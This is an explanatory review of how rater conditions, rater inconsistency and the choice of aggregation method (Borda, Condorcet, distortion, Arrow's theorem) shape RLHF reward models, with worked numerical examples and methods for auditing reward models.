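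Research on annotation in general links working conditions to quality. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, cites findings that strict viewing-time limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and make responses more variable. Unlike bias, added variability doesn't systematically push judgments toward one answer. If a fifth of the judgments behind a 60–40 split became coin flips, the split would shrink to 58–42 and the reward gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.32, so the reward model would learn a weaker preference for the same answer.

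Haste biases ratings only if hurried raters rely on a cue that favours one kind of answer, such as length or a learned tone. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters do this. Slowing them down may not fully solve the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people checked an AI system's suggestions. Its conditions included performance-based pay. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest. They spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, and those who took more time overall made more unnecessary corrections. The paper calls its statistical results "somewhat ambiguous", and the task was quite different from comparing two chatbot answers.

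Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a subtler route from working conditions to data. A rater under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate immediately and put off practical advice. If a fraction $f$ of judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the pooled probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

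where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53–47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. At an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would give the comforting one about 65% of the time.

Collecting more judgments under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It might also add little precision, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and a queue of upsetting prompts may make similar errors. By a standard formula from survey statistics, if 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and judgments within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, their judgments give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

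All of these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data of their own. They propose an audit that could count against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for comforting answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, and choices should drift within a session or jump when the workload changes. If choices stay stable after the auditor controls for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test requires records that only companies and vendors hold. Outsiders can check whether a model is unusually comforting when users are distressed, but a company might have designed it that way.

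### Quality checks and what they miss

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. If those people choose at random, removing them reduces noise without changing which answers the group prefers. Checks that compare a rater with colleagues, or with answers prepared by staff, are riskier because they continue the screening test throughout the job, and a rater who wants to keep the job learns to guess the expected answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that checks based on agreement also can't remove a bias shared by everyone working under the same conditions.

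A careful rater who passes every check may still have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to make this point. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, as though many had no opinion and answered anyway. Later work found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

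Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in feedback data. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They classified these as follows.

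| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No underlying attitude | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 |

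In PluriHarms, one participant gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request worded in different technical language. Among pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

The table covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't imply that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. It also concerns scores, whereas preference training mostly uses comparisons. Someone whose score for a friendly greeting varies between 50 and 100 may still choose it over a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, particularly those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. Their argument is strongest for contested questions, where the answers differ in values rather than quality.

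Defenders of standard practice can reply that inconsistency is just noise, and that someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the noise is biased, because the less consistent half of PluriHarms participants rated content as less harmful. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and also has a very high average, so consistency and severity would correlate somewhat even if the consistent raters understood harm no better than the others. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

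They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by hiring a different type of person. The developer could at least find out which questions produce unstable choices by showing raters a small share of pairs twice, with the order of the answers switched or the prompt reworded.

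Stable preferences can mislead too, when raters can't tell whether an answer has the quality they care about. PRISM participants asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, and 9 of those answers contained at least one error. In two instances the participant chose the option with the most mistakes. That is a tiny number, but the mechanism is plausible, because a comparison can reflect a preference for truth only if the rater can tell which answer is true.

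### Throwing disagreement away

When raters disagree, a developer may keep only the majority's choice, which discards answers that many people would have accepted. Or the developer may drop the item as unreliable, which removes exactly the questions on which values differ and leaves the reward model to extrapolate to them from easier ones.

Chua and colleagues tried to measure how often that happens. They wrote prompts from Malaysian online discussions, generated three answers to each, and asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark every answer as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers won a majority, so a rule that keeps only one winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted. For example, a question about when the country became independent can have two right answers, because Malaya became independent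 in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

The 79% shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers independently at that rate, about 81% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. Requiring unanimity gives a similar result: 21.5% of prompts had more than one unanimously accepted answer, compared with about 18% if judgments were independent.

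The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. All three judges accepted a pragmatic answer to a question about how to show solidarity with Gaza at work. Two also accepted an answer that balanced moral principle against career obligations, because it took both seriously. Chua and colleagues also report that one of the three answer positions won only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted its answer on 73. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the number of wins depends heavily on how one breaks ties.

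They didn't train a reward model, so the information loss they describe is in the data. Forcing raters to choose causes this loss before anyone counts votes, because a rater who would accept both answers has to reject one. Letting raters mark both answers as acceptable, or neither, would preserve the information at almost no cost.

### The word "delve" as a test case

ChatGPT overuses words such as "delve", and one popular theory is that it does so because its raters came from countries where formal English uses such words more. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, passed on the theory from the journalist Alex Hern, who pointed to companies outsourcing annotation to countries like Nigeria. The theory depends on four claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: models overuse the words, preference training causes the overuse, raters prefer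 the words, and they prefer them because of their dialect.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delve" rose from 0.58 to 8.50 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words whose use had risen without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did.

To look for the cause, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The post-trained version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model. But post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as training on preferences, so this comparison can't show that preferences caused the change. *The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests that imitation matters more for at least one kind of word choice. It measured how far the one-word answers of several open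 models lay from the answers typical of 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after imitation, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. One-word answers aren't scientific prose, so this result doesn't refute Juzek and Ward.

Two studies tested whether raters like the words. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India had no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without them, but disfavoured abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. In the better-designed 2025 study, Juzek and Ward generated many versions of each abstract and paired one that was rich in words favoured by the post-trained model with one of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Raters chose the version with more of the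 words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested its estimate against zero, when the relevant comparison is with an even split of 50%. The estimate and test statistic imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55% and includes 50%. The preference may well exist, but this experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

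Even if this preference exists, it looks too small to explain the most extreme overuse alone. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. Juzek and Ward are right that optimisation can enlarge a slight preference, but in the idealised formula for the trained model, a gap that size would multiply the odds of an answer by 29 only at a $\beta$ of about 35, far above the 5 that already produced heavy amplification in the begging example. In pairs involving "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants favoured the wordier version only 46.6% of the time. The experiment didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing it in case participants recognised it as a mark of AI writing.

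The dialect explanation has the least support. Everyone in the 2025 experiment came from the Global South, so it had no comparison group from elsewhere. The 2024 study found no sign in an international corpus that the words were especially common in any one variety of English, but most of the corpus's national collections have only about a million words, too few to tell much about such rare words. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the idea on style more broadly. Post-training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English, notably by reducing contractions, but moved Llama 3.1 away from it. This is some evidence that a community's style can carry over into a model but doesn't always do so.

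Juzek and Ward list other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Alternatively, people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same pairs to raters in several countries, matched for age, and vary the reading time. They would then have to train models on each group's choices and count how often each model uses the overused words.

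## Combining disagreeing judgments into one reward

Even a representative panel of careful, well-briefed raters will disagree, and fitting the reward model settles their disagreements without anyone choosing a voting rule. The result is only partly the majority rule that critics often describe. When there are two possible answers, training can make the model give the majority's choice almost every time, even if the majority is modest, but when there are three or more, the answer that most raters rank first can lose to another.

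### From 60–40 to near-unanimity

Take the 60–40 preference for the shelter answer, with its reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, as given, even though it may come from a skewed pool. With only two answers, the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the trained model combine into one line:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} \;+\; \beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the shelter answer, $q_0$ is how often the reference model gives it, and $q$ is how often the trained model gives it. The first term on the right comes from the reference model, and the second comes from the feedback. With $p$ fixed at 60%, $q$ is as follows.

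| Reference model gives the shelter answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 69% | 92% | 99% |

The middle row shows the effect of feedback alone, because the reference model had no lean. In the top row, the reference model leaned against the raters' preference. At β = 1, the trained model gives the shelter answer only 27% of the time, and someone who looked only at that model might conclude that the raters disliked the answer. At a β of about 4.4, the two influences happen to produce 60%, which would look like a faithful copy of the raters' preferences. If the raters had split evenly, the second term would be zero and the model would keep its original share of shelter answers at any β.

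In the bottom row, the reference model already matched the raters exactly. Training moved it away from them because the formula adds the raters' preference to the same preference already in the model.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) based their criticism on this property in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They showed that the trained model can misrepresent the raters even when the reward model represents them perfectly. At β = 1 it matches them only if the reference model gives all answers equally often, which no real language model does. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the model practically disregards the minority's preference. This can happen when the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, or when optimisation is strong. With no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough for the model to give the majority's answer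 every time.

The 51–49 case depends on removing the penalty. From an even reference model, a 51% majority becomes 60% at β = 10 and would need a β of about 115 to reach 99%. Larger majorities reach 99% at a much lower β. Xiao and colleagues note that at a setting equivalent to β = 10, a preference above 70% becomes more than 99%, and by the same formula a majority of about 61% is enough.

Xiao and colleagues also ran experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two answers and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. One answer usually received nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. This confirms that real reference models are far from neutral between two texts, but it is weaker evidence that they are far from neutral between two opinions. The probability of a text is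 the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and they suspect that length explains much of the result. Two paraphrases of the same advice could show the same imbalance. Testing whether a view has collapsed would require grouping answers by the position they take and adding up the probabilities in each group.

Some developers amplify the majority's preference before optimisation begins. In a survey of how voting theory applies to this kind of training, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the split as noise. A 60–40 preference then enters the data as 100–0. With no opposing votes, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite best reward gap between the two answers, so the gap keeps growing until some other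 part of the training procedure limits it. The model would then give the shelter answer almost every time, even at β = 1.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose the model can give three answers to the question about begging: give cash, give to a shelter, or give nothing. 55% of raters rank cash first, the shelter second and giving nothing last. The other 45% rank the shelter first, giving nothing second and cash last. Cash wins a majority vote against either of the other answers by 55 to 45. Every rater prefers the shelter to giving nothing.

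If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model nevertheless puts the shelter first.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 72.5% | 0.53 | 55% | 93% |
| Cash | 55% | 0 | 33% | 7% |
| Nothing | 22.5% | −0.99 | 12% | under 0.1% |

The last two columns assume a reference model that gives the three answers equally often. At β = 5, the answer that a majority prefers to every alternative appears only 7% of the time.

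The second column is a Borda count, the voting rule that ranks options by their average success against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary reward learning ranks answers in this order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the result to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

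The proof is short. Fitting the reward model means adjusting each answer's reward until its predicted wins, added up over all its comparisons, equal its actual wins. In symbols, the best fit satisfies

$$\text{Borda}(y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

where $z$ is an answer drawn at random from those that raters compare. The right-hand side is the average probability, according to the fitted rewards, that $y$ beats $z$. It rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. Only the averages have to match. In the example, the fitted rewards predict that cash beats the shelter 37% of the time and beats nothing 73% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, since the true figure is 55% each time, but they average 55%.

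Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters compare pairs chosen uniformly at random, data is unlimited, and the reward model can give any answer any reward. Under those conditions, pooling favours answers that do reasonably well against all the others. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Whether that is a flaw depends on the question. The shelter answer is nobody's last choice, whereas 45% of the raters like cash least, so a town council or a company that wants few complaints might well prefer the shelter. A critic who expects preference training to enforce the majority's first choice would be looking for the wrong problem here.

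### The pairs that raters happen to compare

The assumption of equal comparisons affects the winner. Suppose instead that the answers in the comparison data come from a language model that rarely advises giving nothing. If $w$ is the share of sampled answers that give that advice, then

$$\text{Borda(cash)} - \text{Borda(shelter)} = 0.05 - 0.5\,w$$

and cash regains first place once $w$ falls below 10%. If one of 20 sampled answers advises giving nothing, cash ranks first. If three of the 20 do, the shelter ranks first. No rater has changed their mind about anything, and the answer that tips the result is one that nobody ranks first.

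The two extra answers could even be paraphrases of the first. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof by Procaccia and others that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates. They think the problem arises naturally in language models, which tend to produce many versions of a few substantive answers. How often each version appears depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered answers as on what people want.

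So the source of the candidate answers has some influence on how the raters' votes count. That source is often the reference model or an earlier version of it, so the model's own tendencies enter a stage that is supposed to record human preferences. DPO doesn't avoid this, because it follows the same Borda ordering when the candidate answers come from the reference model. *Aggregation* lists ways real projects depart from that condition. They may oversample long or controversial answers, or have different groups of raters judge different pairs, which makes an answer's score depend partly on who saw it.

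The assumption that the reward model can give any answer any reward is also unrealistic, because the model uses the same parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others about reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. With such models, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because the weights that best fit the comparisons overall can get a unanimous one wrong. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, and most developers train the features as well as the weights. But it does mean that Borda describes an idealised reward model, and a real one can do worse.

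Borda counts also reward tactical voting, which, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, supporters of cash could claim to prefer giving nothing to giving to a shelter. If 36 of the 55 did so, the shelter's score would fall to 54.5%, and cash would win with 55%. This would require coordination and some knowledge of the other raters' views. Contractors paid by the task have little reason to try it, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

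### What a comparison leaves out

When preferences are pooled, a mild preference counts as much as a serious need. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. After the company trains it on users' feedback, the assistant mentions the grant less often, and the students who needed the information lose far more than the others gain.

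Suppose that 80 of 100 users each lose one point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20 each gain 20 points. Mentioning it gives the group a net gain of 320 points. Yet the comparisons favor leaving it out by 80 to 20, so the reward gap is $\ln 4$, and at β = 5 a model with no initial preference would leave the grant out 99.9% of the time. If the 20 users gained only one point each, the comparisons would be identical, but leaving the grant out would be the right decision by total benefit.

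Since both cases produce the same data, no algorithm can distinguish them from that data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, there is some population for which the method does not rank answers by their average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that reward learning does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. Pooling therefore works well when disagreement resembles noise of equal size for every answer, but it fails when a few answers matter enormously to a few people, as the grant does. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences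 could be dangerous, and a Borda count limits how much such people can sway the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when pooling mixes two standards of judgment. In one part of Anthropic's early preference data, raters chose the more helpful of two answers, and in another they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, without labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. They then tested all three models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

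| Reward model trained on | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but lost much of the protection. Pooling thus produced a compromise that nobody had asked for, although the disagreement came from the instructions rather than from rival social groups. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant on them.

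### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present the bluntest verdict, an "impossibility result" for training with a single reward. They assume that the population consists of distinct groups, that a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward parameters describes each group, and that the developer has unlimited data but fits one set of parameters to everybody. They then prove a minimum distance between the pooled parameters and those of any group $u$:

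$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi^*_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2D}\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_k)$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the pooled parameters, $\phi^*_u$ is the group's own parameters, and $\eta_k$ is group $k$'s share of the feedback. TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two groups' choices differ, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the mismatch carries over to the trained model.

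The minimum error is larger for smaller groups. If two groups supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, the smaller group's minimum error is four times the larger group's, because the smaller group differs from a larger share of the pool.

The result is correct but weaker than its name suggests. One set of parameters can't equal two different sets, so when groups differ, at least one group must get a reward other than its own. This doesn't show that the minority gets nothing, or that a better single model exists. If half a town wants the assistant to recommend cash and the other half wants it never to, any policy that treats all users alike will disappoint some of them.

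In other cases the conflict is avoidable. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review example, the majority wants positive sentiment and is indifferent to length, while the minority wants short texts and is indifferent to sentiment. A short, positive review would please both groups, so if a pooled reward neglects brevity, the fault lies in how it weights the two preferences. An auditor who finds a group badly served should therefore ask whether any single model could have served it better without hurting the others.

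### Distortion and the reply to it

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether pooling at least produces a model that satisfies people well on average. They measure this by distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 means the model does as well as possible, and 2 means it delivers half the average satisfaction people could have had.

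In the paper's model, each person has a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for each answer. Each person chooses between two answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter $\eta$ that sets how consistently they choose the answer that satisfies them more. (The paper calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) At $\eta = 5$, a person chooses the more satisfying answer 99% of the time if their satisfactions are 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons go to infinity.

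Suppose that 19% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and none from B, while 81% get 0.1 from B and none from A. Average satisfaction is 0.19 with A and 0.081 with B. But at $\eta = 5$, A wins only $0.19 \times 0.993 + 0.81 \times 0.378$, or about 49.5%, of the comparisons. Strong optimisation therefore leads to B, which has a slim majority but gives people less than half the average satisfaction of A. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but this barely shows in the votes because a person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

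Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each person contributes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\eta/2$ for some population, or roughly 2.5 at $\eta = 5$. Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$, and has no limit if the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently. The comparison is fair to RLHF because it includes only models that stay equally close to the reference model. DPO has the same distortion in this setting. A method that optimises against the pairwise preferences directly achieves the minimum.

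These are worst cases over every possible population, so they show that RLHF can fail this badly, but not that any model in use has.

Haghtalab, one of the three researchers, then joined Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in a reply. Their *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference model gives. They analyse RLHF with a cap on rewards, again assuming that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$, where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the reference model. $B$ is about 2.3 if some answers are ten times as common in one as in the other, and about 4.6 if they are a hundred times as common. With no mismatch,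 RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

The begging example shows a mild version of this mechanism. The reward ranks the shelter above cash if the comparison data include many answers that advise giving nothing. If the reference model almost never gives that advice, the ranking depends on comparisons with an answer users would hardly ever see.

The two papers are compatible, and the practical question is how large the mismatch is. The reply offers some reassurance to developers who sample pairs from the reference model, but less to those who reuse public comparisons, such as the votes behind Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model, which came partly from visitors comparing chatbots built by many different companies. Yet Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking for deliberately varied answers, which moves the data away from what the reference model would normally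 produce. A moderate mismatch may be acceptable for the sake of variety, since the loss grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, but nobody seems to have measured both effects in one system.

Average satisfaction can also be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) is an early study of distortion group by group.

### The case for majority consistency

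Theorists had generally concluded that RLHF breaks the basic rules of fair voting, such as Condorcet consistency, which requires that an answer that beats every other answer by a majority (a Condorcet winner) come first. Cash is a Condorcet winner in the example above, but Borda puts it second. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, arguing that in practice at most one person usually labels each pair, so the data record every comparison as 100–0. They prove that reward learning from such data ranks a Condorcet winner first, if there is one. It also does so when several people label each pair and the developer settles each pair by majority vote before fitting the reward. That procedure amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

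When each pair has only one label, the "majority" choice is whatever that one rater chose. Suppose three different raters, drawn at random from the population in the example, each judge one of the three pairs. They could produce the following records.

| Record | Probability | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Cash beats both other answers | 30% | Cash |
| Shelter beats both other answers | 45% | Shelter |
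| Each answer beats one other | 25% | Three-way tie |

The theorem holds in every row, yet the shelter comes first more often than cash, the population's majority winner. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts, each with a single label, has to generalise across them. This effectively fits it to the pooled percentages again, so its ranking should be close to the Borda ordering. That is an inference about how reward models generalise, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

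The second condition, a majority vote on each pair, does select the population's majority winner if enough people vote, by recording a 55–45 split as 100–0. In the example, the trained model would almost always recommend cash, although 45% of people rank it last. Adopting this rule fixes the failure to respect the majority but increases amplification. The paper concedes a related point by showing that RLHF fails the paper's own criterion for fairly reflecting the preferences of separate groups.

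### What pooled data cannot reveal

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers can't identify groups with conflicting preferences from pooled comparisons alone. Many combinations of group sizes and group preferences fit the same data, and collecting more pooled comparisons doesn't narrow them down. For example, many such combinations could have produced the 180 votes for A in the two-group example.

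In the paper's small demonstration on artificial data, two groups have opposite preferences on five attributes, and one reward model learns from both. The preferences cancel out, so the fitted reward is close to zero everywhere. The model's average squared error is 0.008 when it predicts the pooled choices, but 0.06 to 0.07 when it predicts the choices of either group. A developer who checked only the fit to pooled data would miss these larger errors.

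Opposing preferences can cancel out in a pooled reward instead of being amplified. If half of users want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, both styles earn the same reward, and training leaves the model's tone as it was in the reference model. The data look the same as if nobody cared about tone. This is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often real groups are so directly opposed.

The claim that sample size doesn't help applies to data with no record of who made which choice. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two linked comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. These results require fairly strong assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of answers. But they are another reason to attach a pseudonymous identifier to every judgment, because linking one person's choices across several prompts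 preserves information that pooling discards.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Discussions of pooled preferences often reach for Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The theorem says that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
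- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person dictates the result.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

*Aggregation* explains that a Borda count meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. In the begging example, if the 45% who ranked the shelter first switch to preferring cash over giving nothing, cash scores 77.5% and the shelter 72.5%. Cash overtakes the shelter even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

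Arrow's theorem means that a developer who pools rankings must accept some awkward behaviour. It doesn't show that pooling is hopeless, that all rules are equally bad, or that the majority will dominate, and it has no bearing on whether the raters represent anybody. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when the developer knows how strongly people feel and can compare that strength between people. It also concerns a collective ranking, whereas a language model can give different answers in different conversations.

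Some of these limits matter when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. If each pair is compared equally often, the reward model gives all three answers the same reward, and the trained model produces them as often as the reference model did. That isn't obviously unfair, unless the reference model already strongly favored some of the answers over others.

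Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the disagreement over cash and the shelter. If the three answers are ordered from most to least generous, with the shelter in the middle, each rater has a favourite and likes the other answers less the further they are from it in either direction. When all raters have such preferences, which voting theorists call single-peaked, majority preferences never form a cycle, and choosing the median rater's favourite satisfies all the usual requirements. The median rater here wants cash, while the Borda count still picks the shelter. A developer has to decide whether an answer should win because most people like it best or because hardly anyone objects to it, and using reward learning settles that choice by default.

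## Auditing the reward model before it is used

A finished reward model reflects who the raters were, what instructions they received and how their judgments were pooled. It can score any text, including answers no rater saw, so a developer can check it for skew before starting reinforcement learning. Reward models are also easier to test than chatbots, which may refuse to discuss a topic such as abortion or answer differently each time. A conventional reward model scores every text it is given, and the same text gets the same score each time.

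### Three ways to question it

The simplest test uses matched pairs, two answers to the same prompt that differ in only one respect, such as political stance or dialect. An auditor scores many pairs with the reward model and reports how often one kind of answer scores higher, and by how much. Even small gaps matter because strong optimisation enlarges them.

A second test puts survey questions to the reward model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted this method from work on finished language models. Each survey option $c$ receives a reward $r(q,c)$ as an answer to question $q$, and a formula turns the rewards into a distribution of opinion:

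$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

This is also the distribution that a trained model would have at $\beta = 1$ if its reference model gave every option equally often. When the options form a scale, Elle compares the distribution with a group's survey answers by computing

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

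The result depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, as an invented example shows.

| | Very good | Good | Bad | Very bad | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.84 |
| Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 46% | 28% | 17% | 10% | 0.97 |

Halving the rewards raises alignment from 0.84 to 0.97, even though the ranking of the options stays the same and a developer could cancel the change by doubling β. The raw alignment figure is therefore a poor measure of which opinions a reward model favours. Elle found that the figure depended mainly on the choice of reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for the participants in PRISM, and so gave more weight to how each model ranked the groups.

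Both of these tests require the auditor to choose the answers in advance. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) avoided this by scoring every word and word fragment in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-word answer, but few real questions have one-word answers.

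### A left lean and a Southern one

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, tested reward models for political lean with 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on standard preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Other researchers had already reported a left lean in finished models, and this result suggested that reward models might be partly responsible.

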